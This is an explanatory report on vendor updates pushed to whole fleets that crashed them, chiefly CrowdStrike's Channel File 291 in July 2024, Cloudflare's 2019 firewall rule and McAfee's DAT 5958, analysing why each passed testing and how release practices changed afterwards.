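# Faulty centrally pushed updates that crashed whole fleets at once

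## How one update reaches every machine

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to the Windows computers it protects, and those that loaded it crashed. The company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). At a U.S. House hearing that September, committee chairman Mark Green said about 8.5 million devices had crashed and described grounded flights, cancelled medical procedures and emergency calls that did not go through.

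Many suppliers can change something on every machine they serve within minutes or seconds, as CrowdStrike did that morning. All the machines, servers or agents that take updates from one supplier make up a fleet. Central updating exists because it helps the fleet. Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike senior vice president who testified at the hearing, argued that stopping a breach at one customer provides a new defence for all the others. The same system can also deliver a faulty update to the whole fleet.

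### The path of one update

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called the sensor on each customer's machine to watch for signs of an attack. Falcon's cloud service sends the sensor instructions about what to look for.

An update begins when a detection engineer learns of a new attack technique and writes a rule for it by filling in the fields of a template already in the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a program called the Content Validator then compares the rule with a definitions file, which lists how many fields the template has and what kind of data belongs in each. For a new rule on an established template, CrowdStrike at that time relied on this comparison and on earlier tests of the template, without giving the rule its own trial run.

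The cloud service then bundles the rules into a binary file and offers it to the fleet. Machines received these files almost at once. Meyers testified that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers "in one session". A machine that stayed offline from 04:09 to 05:27 on 19 July never received the bad file.

The sensor then writes the file to disk, and its interpreter reads the file and compares the rules in it with activity on the machine. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error stops the whole computer and not just one application. That part also starts before ordinary programs do.

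Last, sensors on the machines continually send measurements back to the supplier. A crashed computer sends nothing, so a missing report can be as informative as a bad one. CrowdStrike measured its recovery by comparing the number of connected sensors with the week before, and by 29 July about 99% had returned. Such reports can limit the damage only if some machines are still waiting for the update when the reports arrive, and in July 2024 none were.

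### Code, content and server-side changes

The sensor is program code, and CrowdStrike released new versions of it gradually. Each version went through automated tests, then to the company's own staff, then to a group of early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The file of 19 July was a content update, which is data or configuration that changes what installed software does without replacing its code. Content updates did not go through these stages, and even customers who kept an older sensor received new content at the same time as everyone else.

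In a server-side change, the supplier alters only its own computers, and users get the change the next time they send a request. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* says this makes launches far easier than they are for software on individual workstations. Google sometimes performs up to 70 launches a week, by its own definition of a launch. When a server-side change goes wrong, customers have nothing to repair, but they usually can't stay on an older version either.

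These categories overlap because "server-side" describes where a change happens, while "code" and "content" describe what changes. Cloudflare, whose servers relay traffic between many websites and their visitors, changes both code and content on those servers, and for years it handled the two very differently.

### Why content skips the queue

When companies rush out an update, it is usually because of a new attack. Cloudflare sells a firewall that inspects web requests, and its rules need attention whenever somebody publishes a new way to break into common software. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counted 476 requests to change those rules in 60 days, about one every three hours. Cloudflare's release process for code took hours or days, but firewall rules bypassed it by design. They went through Quicksilver, a system for distributing settings,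 and 99% of changes reached every machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds.

Customers who change a setting on their own website expect it to take effect immediately. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's internal changes used the same fast system as its customers' settings.

The other reason is that CrowdStrike habitually did not treat content as code. The Record reported that Meyers told the House subcommittee this was because content was "strictly configuration information". That describes the file accurately but is a poor guide to the risk, because the file determines what the code on the machine does next.

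Some updates are clearly urgent, and Meyers warned that customers who now choose to delay content updates go without the latest threat information in the meantime. But CrowdStrike's July 2024 file was meant to collect data on possible new techniques, and the rule that took Cloudflare down in July 2019 was, by Graham-Cumming's account, a non-emergency change. Both went to every machine at once because all updates of their kind did. In 2025, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

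Microsoft's description of its own practice suggests that updates can be released in stages without taking weeks. Its Defender security product receives code and driver updates monthly, after weeks of testing, and data about new threats up to several times a day. *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* acknowledges that the threat data cannot go through the monthly process. Microsoft still sends it to internal devices first, then to early-access customers, then gradually to the rest. The company also confines these updates to parts of Defender that run outside the kernel, so that a bad one should be less able to crash the computer even if nobody spots the error in time.

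### How data can crash code that passed its tests

A hypothetical program watches for suspicious events. For each event, it passes a small parser a list of 20 values, such as the name of the file involved, the user and the time of day. The parser compares these values with rules from a data file. Each rule has one pattern per field, and an asterisk matches any value. The specification for the rule file mistakenly has 21 fields.

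```
Values in memory:   1, 2, 3, ... 20
Rule A:   field 1 = "report.exe"    field 21 = *
Rule B:   field 1 = "report.exe"    field 21 = "admin"
```

Rule A works because an asterisk requires no comparison, so the parser never tries to read a 21st value. If every test has an asterisk in that position, every test passes. The program ships and runs for months before an engineer writes Rule B. The automatic checker finds the 21 fields that the specification calls for and approves the file. On the customer's machine, the parser then tries to read a 21st value from the memory just past the end of the list. That memory may hold leftover data, or it may hold an address that the parser has no right to read, in which case the processor raises a fault. Because the parser runs in the kernel, the fault crashes Windows instead of closing a single application.

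Nobody changed any code that day. The numbers 20 and 21, and the wildcards that hid the mismatch during testing, come from the actual CrowdStrike crash. A single check that the requested field was within the list would have prevented the bad read, and CrowdStrike added one on 25 July. Running the old tests more often would not have caught the fault, because none of them contained the kind of rule that triggered it.

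Data can also do harm without sending a program to the wrong place in memory. Cloudflare's 2019 firewall rule contained a search pattern that was valid but very slow to run. Graham-Cumming shows this with a simplified version, which takes 23 steps to match "x=x" and 555 steps when 20 x's follow the equals sign. When run on real web traffic, the full pattern used up the processing capacity of Cloudflare's servers.

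More testing helps, but Google's *Canarying Releases* assumes that test environments never quite match the real service and that some defects will get through. In Google's experience, most of its incidents begin with a push of either program code or configuration, which gives little support to the idea that configuration changes are safer than code changes.

### The vocabulary of a careful release

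A *staged rollout* releases a change to successively larger groups, called *rings*, with a check before each step. The supplier watches the first and smallest ring, the *canary*, for signs of harm. Even this ring can be large, and Microsoft's first ring for Defender's monthly updates covers millions of its own devices. Google compares the canary with the part of the service that still runs the old version, so that it does not mistake a general network problem for a bad release.

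*Soak time* is how long a change runs in one ring before it moves to the next. The right length depends on how often a team releases, and Google notes that a team with 20 releases a day cannot give each one a week. A *health check* is an automatic test of whether a machine is working or whether a rollout may continue. For its software releases, Cloudflare requires each team to state beforehand which measurements count as success, and a failed step automatically triggers a rollback to the old version.

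A *feature flag* is a setting that turns a piece of installed code on or off for chosen users or regions. Flipping a flag is itself a content update and can go wrong like any other. Cloudflare's second *Code Orange* post, from 2026, names a control flag as part of the company's outage of 5 December 2025.

A *kill switch* is a control, prepared in advance, that quickly disables a feature or change everywhere. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, suggests a more limited control for rollouts, an emergency stop, which keeps a change from reaching more machines but doesn't remove it from those that already have it.

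*Rollback* means returning machines to an earlier version, usually the *last known good*, which is the most recent version recorded as working. This is sometimes hard because a machine must be working well enough to receive the old version. When CrowdStrike withdrew its file at 05:27, it protected computers that had not yet connected, but at first someone had to fix the crashed ones in person. Some systems fall back automatically. Cloudflare's 2026 post describes network software that keeps its old configuration, where possible, if it cannot read a new one.

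The *blast radius* is the share of a fleet, or of its functions, that one fault can reach. Cloudflare reduces it in one service by running separate copies for different groups of customers and applying changes first to the copy for non-paying customers.

A *latent defect* is a fault in installed software that does nothing until particular data or conditions trigger it. CrowdStrike's mismatch of 20 and 21 inputs was in the sensor version that the company made generally available on 28 February 2024, nearly five months before the crash. A staged rollout can miss such a defect because the faulty code can pass through every ring without failing if the data that triggers it does not exist yet. That data may later arrive by the fast route, which has no rings.

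### Four questions for every case

The Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019 is small enough to explain briefly in terms of what the supplier pushed, why the change passed the supplier's checks, how fast it spread, and what made recovery slow.

Cloudflare pushed one new firewall rule in a test mode that examines real traffic without blocking any. The rule still had to run in that mode, and running it caused the problem. A colleague had approved the rule, and it had passed automatic tests, but those tests checked whether the firewall blocked the right requests and allowed the rest, not how much processor time it used. A safeguard against runaway patterns might have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

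The rule went out at 13:42 UTC. The first alarm came three minutes later, long after Quicksilver had finished distributing the rule, and Cloudflare soon lost about 80% of its traffic.

By 14:00 Cloudflare's engineers knew that the firewall was responsible, and at 14:02 they proposed using the kill switch. It took them five minutes to get access to it, because the login service for their internal tools ran on Cloudflare's own network and was also down, and few people had practised the way around it. They used the switch at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. The written rollback plan would have taken even longer, since it required two complete builds of the firewall.

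## Antivirus signature files that removed parts of Windows

Antivirus companies were sending content updates to whole fleets well before CrowdStrike existed, and several of those updates disabled Windows computers. The cause was simpler than CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 and 21 fields. The antivirus program worked as intended, but the new data caused it to mistake part of Windows for a virus and remove it.

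### From a pattern to a missing file

An antivirus program consists of an engine, which examines files and running programs, and a signature file, which lists patterns that identify known malware. A pattern might be a sequence of bytes that occurs in one virus and, ideally, nowhere else. When the engine finds a match, usually without asking anyone, it tries to remove the malicious part of the file, deletes the file, or moves it into quarantine, a locked folder from which Windows can't run it. The engine runs with more privileges than an ordinary user has, because malware could otherwise block its own removal. Those privileges also let it remove files that Windows needs to start.

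A match on a harmless file is a false positive. Most are a nuisance, because a computer still runs without a video player. But signatures often have to deal with files close to the core of Windows. BetaNews' *One very false positive* gives the example of svchost.exe, which hosts background services such as networking and printing. Malware often poses as one of these services, so a signature for it may have to refer to svchost.exe, and a slightly overbroad pattern can match svchost.exe itself.

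### McAfee's DAT 5958

McAfee, then one of the largest antivirus companies, called its signature files DATs and issued a new one to corporate customers every day. It released DAT 5958 on 21 April 2010 at 6 a.m. Pacific time (13:00 UTC), according to the company statement in Prince (2010), *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. The DAT contained a new signature for the virus W32/Wecorl.a, which attacks Windows system files. On many computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the signature also matched the genuine svchost.exe, and McAfee's corporate product, VirusScan Enterprise, quarantined svchost.exe or in some cases deleted it.

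According to Microsoft's alert, which Newton (2010) reproduced in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, an affected computer might shut down after an error in one of the services that programs use to communicate, show a blue screen, or keep running without a network connection. Many machines entered a crash loop, repeatedly shutting down and restarting without the file.

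About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and treated only trauma patients in their emergency rooms, a hospital spokeswoman told the Associated Press. Kentucky state police shut down the computers in their patrol cars, according to the same report, Svensson's *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs*.

The DAT spread less directly than CrowdStrike's file did in 2024. McAfee copied it to download servers, and many companies fetched it with ePolicy Orchestrator, a console that distributes updates to all of a company's PCs. According to Centrality, a British network support firm cited in IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained*, customers typically set this console to distribute updates aggressively to shorten their exposure to viruses.

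By 1:56 p.m. Eastern time, just under five hours after the release, Krebs on Security (2010) had a statement from McAfee that the file was gone from its corporate download servers. Removing it did not help companies whose own consoles already held a copy. According to an attendee's account in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), a McAfee engineer later told a meeting of customers that the company had lacked a quick way to withdraw a bad DAT, because it copied each one out to mirrors and had no central repository to take offline.

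McAfee issued a corrected file, 5959, the same day. McAfee warned that 5959 could take several hours to reach all the download servers, according to *RE*, a post by Danny_Leung91 on the forum of the software distributor BigFix. BigFix had not yet offered 5958 to its customers and kept them on 5957 until the replacement arrived.

### What McAfee had not tested

McAfee first said that the update had passed its quality testing. A day later the company told corporate customers that the tests had not covered Windows XP Service Pack 3 together with VirusScan Enterprise 8.7. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010) quotes McAfee's description of the gap as "inadequate coverage of Product and Operating System combinations". Service Pack 3 was the newest version of Windows XP, and John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner estimated in ITBusiness.ca that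 it had half the enterprise market.

Barry McPherson, McAfee's head of support, attributed the failure to a recent change in the test environment. According to the engineer at the customer meeting, a colleague with about 15 years at the company had altered the environment to match the systems of a government defence customer, and nobody restored the standard version. This account is second-hand, but it fits both of McAfee's own statements. The test system still approved files, and apparently nothing alerted anyone that it had stopped testing one of the main configurations.

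McAfee said that "Scan Processes on Enable" was off by default and that companies that had left it off were safe. Customers disputed that it was always off by default. Mike Davis, Centrality's managing director, told IT World Canada that a fresh installation of the latest ePolicy Orchestrator left the feature off, but that upgrading from an older version turned it on in most cases. If he was right, even a test PC with the correct versions of Windows and VirusScan could have passed if it had been set up from scratch, while companies that had upgraded over several years would still have been exposed.

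McAfee said the fault was confined to Service Pack 3, but this is less certain. The head of infrastructure security at an unnamed IT firm told The Register, in *McAfee false positive bricks enterprise PCs worldwide* (2010), that his machines with Service Packs 1 and 2 had failed too. Scattered reports also came from users of Windows Vista. None of these accounts came with a technical analysis, and people in the middle of an outage can easily mistake one version of Windows for another.

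### Repair by hand

The corrected file could not reach the affected machines the way the faulty one had, because they had lost their network connections along with svchost.exe. In *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, a bulletin for the SANS Internet Storm Center, Bruneau (2010) warned that ePolicy Orchestrator, which had helped spread the faulty file, could not repair the damage for this reason.

The corrected DAT stopped the false match but did not restore the missing file. McAfee instructed technicians, in steps that ABC11 published in *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), to download a repair tool on a working computer, carry it to each broken one on portable media, and start that machine in safe mode if the tool would not otherwise run. The tool first suppressed the faulty signature, because the scanner might otherwise have removed the restored file again. It then looked for a good copy of svchost.exe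 in two folders where Windows keeps spare system files, and after that in McAfee's quarantine. The technician then restarted the machine and installed DAT 5959.

Many of the broken computers therefore still had a working copy of the missing file on their own disks, but no automatic process to put it back. BetaNews pointed out that some also could not read a USB stick, because the service for USB drives ran inside svchost.exe too.

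One reader told Bruneau that he had repaired machines remotely by having them copy a small corrective file from a server at startup, which worked if svchost.exe was still in place. For machines that had to be repaired in person, Steve Shillingford of the forensics firm Solera Networks estimated an average of 30 minutes' labour per PC, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. At that rate, an organisation with 8,000 broken machines faced 4,000 hours of work. CrowdStrike's customers also had to repair machines by hand in 2024, although that update crashed computers without deleting any files.

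### How many machines

McAfee never published a count of affected PCs. It told Channel Futures that the fault affected less than half of one percent of its enterprise accounts and a smaller fraction of home users. An account can be a company with tens of thousands of PCs, so the percentage gives little indication of how many machines were affected. About a week later, chief executive David DeWalt told investors that the bug hit more than 100 large corporate customers and several thousand consumers, as CIOL reported in *McAfee outlook misses as software bug bites*.

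Outside estimates of the number of affected computers varied widely. The Associated Press judged from online postings that there were at least thousands and possibly hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gave an early range of 30,000 to 60,000 without naming a source. IEEE Spectrum mentioned guesses as high as 300,000. McAfee said it protected 60 million business users, and half of one percent of that is exactly 300,000, so the guess may come from wrongly applying McAfee's percentage to its number of users.

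Reports from individual organisations are a better guide:

| Organisation | PCs affected | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A large US multinational, unnamed | 50,000 | US reports, in Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* |
| A Swedish telephone company | 17,000 | A security researcher, in Dark Reading |
| Swedish municipalities | 10,000 | The same researcher |
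| University of Michigan health system and medical school | 8,000 of 25,000 | Local press, in The Independent |
| A school district, unnamed | over 5,000 | A forum post, in The Register |
| Upstate University Hospital, Syracuse | 2,500 of 6,000 | A hospital spokeswoman, in The Independent |

These figures add up to more than 90,000, though the three largest are second-hand. Tens of thousands seems a safe estimate for the total, and a few hundred thousand is possible but unproven. The two hospital systems lost only about a third and two-fifths of their PCs, respectively, so the same file could leave most of an organisation's machines running.

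### The same mistake at other companies

Symantec had made a similar mistake three years earlier. At about 1 a.m. Beijing time on 18 May 2007, it released an update that misidentified two Windows files, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, as a backdoor called Haxdoor. According to Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007), this happened only on Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP Service Pack 2 with certain patches. The computers kept working until they were restarted, then showed a blue screen. Users could repair them by replacing both files from a restore CD, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Symantec AV problem on XP SP2 Simplified Chinese*.

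Estimates of the number of PCs damaged ranged from 7,000 to millions. Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers* attributes the figure of millions to China's state news agency. Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007) gives a figure of tens of thousands.

On 9 November 2008, AVG, whose free antivirus program was popular with home users, sent out a signature that wrongly identified user32.dll as a Trojan. In a statement in TechSpot (2008), AVG said the signature had matched one version of the file, 5.1.2600.3099, and that the problem affected only the Dutch, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish editions of Windows XP. The program asked users before deleting the file, but if they agreed, their computers would not start or restarted endlessly, according to Dark Reading. Digital Trends described the repair, which required users to start the recovery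 console from their Windows disc, disable AVG and restore the file.

In March 2013, AVG again mistook a Windows system file, wintrust.dll, for a trojan, and again only on Windows XP. Users who deleted the file could not start their computers. They needed a rescue CD and a copy of the file from a working machine, according to MajorGeeks' *AVG anti-virus software mistakes Windows system file for a trojan* (2013).

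One of McAfee's earlier failures involved the same product, VirusScan Enterprise 8.7, less than a year before DAT 5958. A service pack issued on 27 May 2009 flagged Windows system files as malware, and customers reported PCs and servers that would no longer start. *McAfee downplays service pack fail* (Leyden, 2009) reported that McAfee withdrew the service pack on 2 June. The release changed the program as well as its data and stayed available for six days, so a slower schedule alone does not prevent this kind of fault.

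The other, DAT 4715 in 2006, removed legitimate software but no part of Windows. *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* collects messages that administrators sent to the SANS Internet Storm Center. They had lost Oracle database files, Dell management tools and the programming language Perl. One reported that the scanner had flagged an original Microsoft Office CD.

### Lists of files that the scanner must not remove

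The Symantec, AVG and 2010 McAfee signatures all flagged files that belong to Windows, and a list of protected files could have stopped all three. Such a list usually stores fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if even one byte changes. Before removing a file, the scanner computes its fingerprint and looks it up in the list of genuine Windows files. If the fingerprint is there, the file is exactly what Microsoft shipped, so the signature must be wrong. If a virus has altered the file, the fingerprint won't match and the scanner can remove the file.

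Checking a file's fingerprint as well as its name also makes it harder for malware to hide behind the protection given to svchost.exe. Any file can have that name, so a list of names alone might let malware through. Malware that injects itself into the running svchost.exe usually leaves the copy on disk unchanged, so deleting that copy would not be the right fix anyway.

After its faulty 2010 update, McAfee promised to add a list of critical system files to Artemis, a service that compares suspicious files with a database on the company's servers. The Register noted in *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) that the industry was already using such lists to reduce false positives, and asked why McAfee's had been missing or had failed.

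A fingerprint list protects only the files it includes, though. Windows XP came in many languages and at many patch levels, and a list compiled from English-language machines might well have lacked the files that Symantec and AVG removed. McAfee's testing had the same gap. Keeping the list on a server also exposes it to server faults. In July 2013 a server problem made Artemis produce false positives, and *McAfee Artemis/GTI File Reputation False Positive* (Ullrich, 2013) quotes a reader whose scanner was "eating files again".

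A second rule would cover some of these gaps. The scanner could raise an alarm and wait for further checks before acting on any of the few files Windows needs to start, whatever the fingerprint. Pescatore thought McAfee's program should at least have shown a warning before touching svchost.exe. AVG's experience in 2008 suggests that the warning should go to the supplier or an administrator, because a home user has no good way to judge whether user32.dll is a Trojan.

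One test machine of the right kind would also have caught most of these faults, if the testers had restarted it. Users affected by Symantec's update noticed nothing until they rebooted. DAT 4715 would probably have failed on any test PC with the usual office programs. Choosing the right machine is harder for a fault like AVG's, which involved five language editions, and staged rollouts have the same problem.

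### Did signatures have to ship that fast?

Antivirus companies had to respond quickly to new attacks, as Cloudflare did with its firewall rules. Jason Miller of Shavlik Technologies, which made patching software, pointed out in Prince (2010), *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, that suppliers typically released several signature files a day and many businesses could not test each one. Pescatore said that businesses had routinely tested them seven or eight years earlier but had since stopped.

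Protected-file lists don't delay an update, since the check happens on the customer's machine at the moment of removal. A restart test takes minutes, a small part of a daily update cycle. Pescatore suggested that customers either try each update on one standard PC through a reboot or wait a few hours to see whether other users reported problems, rather than go back to fully testing every signature.

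Some customers already did something similar. One of Bruneau's readers sent every DAT to a group of evaluation machines before the rest, and reported that this had worked well. Others asked McAfee to automate the process, so that ePolicy Orchestrator would send each new file to a test group, wait perhaps four hours, and then release it to everyone.

Delaying updates works less well as general advice. 404 Tech Support asked, "What happens if everybody delays?" Somebody has to install each update first, and the supplier can arrange that better than thousands of separate customers can. After the incident, McAfee planned to pass each DAT through its main laboratory, a second laboratory and its own IT department before release.

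The threat that DAT 5958 was meant to detect also did little to justify rushing the update. IT World Canada called W32/Wecorl.a a relatively minor threat, although McAfee stressed in its statement that it attacked critical system files. For a fast-spreading worm, a few hours' delay might do more harm than an occasional false positive. To compare the two, a company would need to know how many of its detections came from the newest signature file rather than older ones. 404 Tech Support wanted McAfee's software to report that number, because administrators were rushing out a new file almost every day without knowing it.

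## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024: how one data file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 caused the company's own software to read from an invalid memory address. Because that software ran in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer. McAfee's DAT 5958 had disabled computers differently, by removing a file that Windows needed.

### From driver to data file

The program that failed, csagent.sys, is a kernel driver. Windows loads drivers into its kernel, often to operate hardware, but security companies also use them to monitor other programs. Windows notifies csagent.sys when a program creates or changes a file or creates a *named pipe*, a channel for passing data between programs. Most named pipes are harmless, but some attackers' tools use them, and CrowdStrike wanted its sensor to recognise the malicious ones.

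Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives reasons for running security software in the kernel. A kernel driver can observe the whole system, start before malware does, and resist attempts by an attacker with administrator rights to switch it off, and it may also be faster.

CrowdStrike's rules for named pipes depend on a *Template Type*, which is program code with a fixed set of fields. CrowdStrike's glossary compares Template Types to "pre-made forms". CrowdStrike compiles them into the sensor, so customers get a new Template Type only with a new sensor version. Version 7.11 introduced one for interprocess communication (IPC), the exchange of data between programs.

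A *Template Instance* is data, like a completed form. An engineer fills in each field with a text pattern for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike bundles the instances for one Template Type into a numbered *channel file*, and the IPC file is Channel File 291. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), this file is in a folder under the Windows drivers directory, and its name ends in .sys. Driver names can also end in .sys, but Channel File 291 is not a driver.

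The Content Validator checks the instances against the definitions file before release, and the sensor's *Content Interpreter* applies them on the customer's machine.

### How the mismatch survived testing

The definitions file listed 21 inputs for the IPC Template Type, but the sensor's code passed only 20 values to the Interpreter. CrowdStrike later corrected the code to supply 21, so 21 was apparently the intended number.

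The definitions file also determines which fields engineers see on the screen where they write rules. They saw 21 fields, and the Validator tested their rules assuming 21 inputs. Neither step checked that number against the code already on customers' machines.

CrowdStrike ran automated tests of that code on every supported version of Windows, using a fixed set of 12 cases. But the people who prepared the test channel file chose its data by hand and put a wildcard in field 21 of every instance, so the Interpreter never needed the 21st value. CrowdStrike says the tests concentrated on whether the right data flowed through the template and produced the right alerts; neither check required using field 21.

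CrowdStrike made version 7.11 generally available on 28 February 2024. On 5 March it stress-tested the template on a range of operating systems and workloads. These tests use an instance that matches any possible value, which puts the sensor under load but is poorly suited to finding a missing input. The template passed, and CrowdStrike released the first instance to customers the same day. It released three more between 8 and 24 April. All four had a wildcard in field 21 and worked as expected.

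On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more instances, one of which had a real pattern in field 21. The company said it trusted them because of the March stress test, the Validator's approval and the success of the earlier instances. None of these had made the sensor look up a 21st value.

### The failed read

CrowdStrike released the new version of Channel File 291 at 04:09 UTC. A sensor that received it crashed the next time Windows notified it of interprocess communication, when the Interpreter tried to compare the 21st value with the new pattern. The wait was presumably short, since ordinary Windows programs also communicate through named pipes.

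CrowdStrike published part of a crash dump, a record of the computer's memory at the moment of failure. It shows the 20 values as an array of 8-byte slots. Each slot contains the address of a short record, which in turn gives the length of a piece of text and the place where the text is stored. With the addresses shortened to their last four digits, the array looks like this:

```
Slot    Location    Contents
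 1      f280        address of record 1  (f320)
 2      f288        address of record 2  (f330)
 ...
20      f318        address of record 20 (f450)
------- end of the array -------
21      f320        ffffd6030000006a  (not a valid address)
```

The channel file specified index 20, which means the 21st slot because the count starts at zero. The Interpreter therefore moved 20 × 8 = 160 bytes from the start of the array, from f280 to f320 in the dump's hexadecimal notation. This put it just past the last slot, where it read the next eight bytes as the address of another record.

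CrowdStrike does not explain where the invalid value came from. In the dump, record 1 also begins at f320, so the Interpreter seems to have read the beginning of that record as an address. The value's last digits, 6a, are 106 in decimal, a plausible length for a piece of text, and its first half looks like the remains of an old address. Microsoft's dump from another crash has an invalid address of the same form, ending in 74.

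Before using the address, the code checked only that it was not zero, the value programmers commonly use to mark an empty entry. The address passed this check but did not point to valid memory, so when the code tried to read from it, the processor raised a fault and Windows shut down with a blue screen. CrowdStrike had designed the Interpreter to handle errors caused by bad content, but according to the Windows debugger's description of this error, ordinary exception handling cannot protect against it.

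Microsoft's analysis of crash reports confirmed the invalid read in csagent.sys and found that the machine had read Channel File 291. Microsoft did not investigate how the file's contents led to the invalid read, so the explanation involving 20 and 21 inputs comes from CrowdStrike alone. The crash dump supports this explanation well, because it shows 20 valid entries followed by an invalid one. The explanation also fits CrowdStrike's earlier denial that null bytes (zeros) in the channel file had caused the crash.

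Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, gave Congress a less accurate account, describing a configuration with "an extra input for which there was no defined action". According to the root cause analysis, the sensor instead had an instruction to examine an input that was missing.

*Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that out-of-bounds reads ranked sixth among the most common software weaknesses of 2024 in the catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation.

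CrowdStrike reversed the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes, by correcting the content of Channel File 291. This did not fix the fault in the sensor's code.

### The six findings

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings and at least one fix for each. The fixes apply at different stages, from compiling the sensor to releasing a rule.

| Finding | Repair | Probable effect if it had been in place |
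|---|---|---|
| The build process did not check the number of inputs | A check in the compiler, written on 19 July and in use from 27 July | CrowdStrike finds the mismatch before releasing version 7.11 |
| The Interpreter did not check the limits of the array | Two checks added on 25 July, with a hotfix for existing versions due by 9 August | The bad rule arrives, but Windows keeps running |
| Template tests covered too few kinds of pattern | A test with a real pattern in every field of every Template Type | A test machine crashes before 28 February |
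| The Validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs | A temporary limit of field 21 to wildcards, and a general check due by 19 August | The Validator rejects the rule |
| New instances did not get their own test in the Interpreter | Tests of every instance before release | A test machine crashes before customers get the file |
| Instances did not go out in stages | A canary, further rings with soak time between them, and more control for customers | Some machines crash, and CrowdStrike stops the release |

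Any of the first five repairs would probably have prevented the crash. Staged deployment would have limited it, but how much would have depended on the size of the rings and the speed of the monitoring.

The repairs differ in how well they protect against other faults. Counting inputs in the compiler and the Validator prevents a repeat of this mismatch, but it would not catch a valid pattern that takes too long to run, like the one in Cloudflare's firewall in 2019. Checking array limits on the customer's machine protects against a wider range of bad indexes, though only in code that has the check. Testing each new instance in the real Interpreter is the most valuable pre-release repair because nobody has to guess in advance what might go wrong. But the test machine has to produce the right kind of event, since even the July file would have appeared harmless without activity on a named pipe.

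CrowdStrike calls the Validator's mistake a "logic error". The term is fair because the program approved a dangerous rule, but it correctly compared the rule with the definitions file. The larger gap was that no part of the process compared the definitions file with the sensor's code. When CrowdStrike finally made that comparison, it found no other Template Type with the wrong number of inputs on any platform.

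The repairs also took effect at different speeds. CrowdStrike could change the Validator on its own servers, but the array check was missing from code on customers' machines, so adding it required new sensor software. Until a customer installed that hotfix, a real pattern in field 21 could still have crashed its computers, but the Validator's new limit on the field kept such patterns from going out.

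None of the six findings addresses a computer that is already in a crash loop. According to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*, CrowdStrike later added a self-recovery feature that detects repeated crashes and switches the sensor to a safe mode.

### Two release paths

CrowdStrike tested new sensor versions before and after merging them into the main code base, and Microsoft certified them through its Windows Hardware Quality Labs programme. CrowdStrike then released them in stages. Customers could choose the newest version (N) or an older one (N-1 or N-2) for each part of their fleet. A hospital could put N on a few office PCs and N-2 on the computers in its operating theatres.

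CrowdStrike did not release *Rapid Response Content*, its name for the rules in files such as Channel File 291, in stages or let customers choose which version to run. The hospital's office PCs and the computers in its operating theatres would have received the July file in the same session. Staying on N-2, two releases behind the latest sensor, could help only if that sensor version was older than 7.11.

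CrowdStrike gave two accounts of the July update that differ on how urgent it was. On 20 July, it said the update targeted malicious named pipes newly observed in common command-and-control frameworks, which are toolkits that attackers use to control computers they have broken into. Four days later, it said the update was meant to gather data on possible new techniques. Both may be true, because a rule can collect data about pipes already seen in attacks. Even on the more urgent account, it is hard to see why CrowdStrike could not have run the file on its own computers for an hour first. The company had not released an instance for this template since April.

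In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the transcript of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell said that Symantec had responded to its own faulty update in 2007 by releasing updates incrementally, removing code from the kernel and building a way to restore broken systems automatically. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike now treated content updates as code, and that he did not believe this was an industry standard. If Swalwell's account is accurate, a competitor had adopted gradual releases after a similar failure 17 years earlier, though Meyers may still have been right about the industry.

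In a written question, committee chairman Mark Green asked about an article by the news site Semafor in which almost two dozen former employees claimed that CrowdStrike put speed ahead of quality. The company denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage and pointed out that the new rules had passed its regular validation. Meyers also told the subcommittee that everyone had followed the process. That clears the engineers who released the file, but it is a poor defence of a process that let the faulty file through.

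Under the new system, content goes first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, then to general availability. Customers can put a few test machines in the early group, keep most of the others on general availability, and delay or block updates on the most sensitive ones. Meyers said CrowdStrike could not override those choices, even for an urgent threat. VentureBeat also lists content pinning, which lets customers hold the rules, as well as the sensor, at a chosen version.

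### "Not code or a kernel driver"

Both of CrowdStrike's reviews describe Rapid Response Content as configuration data that "is not code or a kernel driver". This is true of Channel File 291, which contains patterns and settings. Windows does not load it as a program, and the driver that reads it is a separate file.

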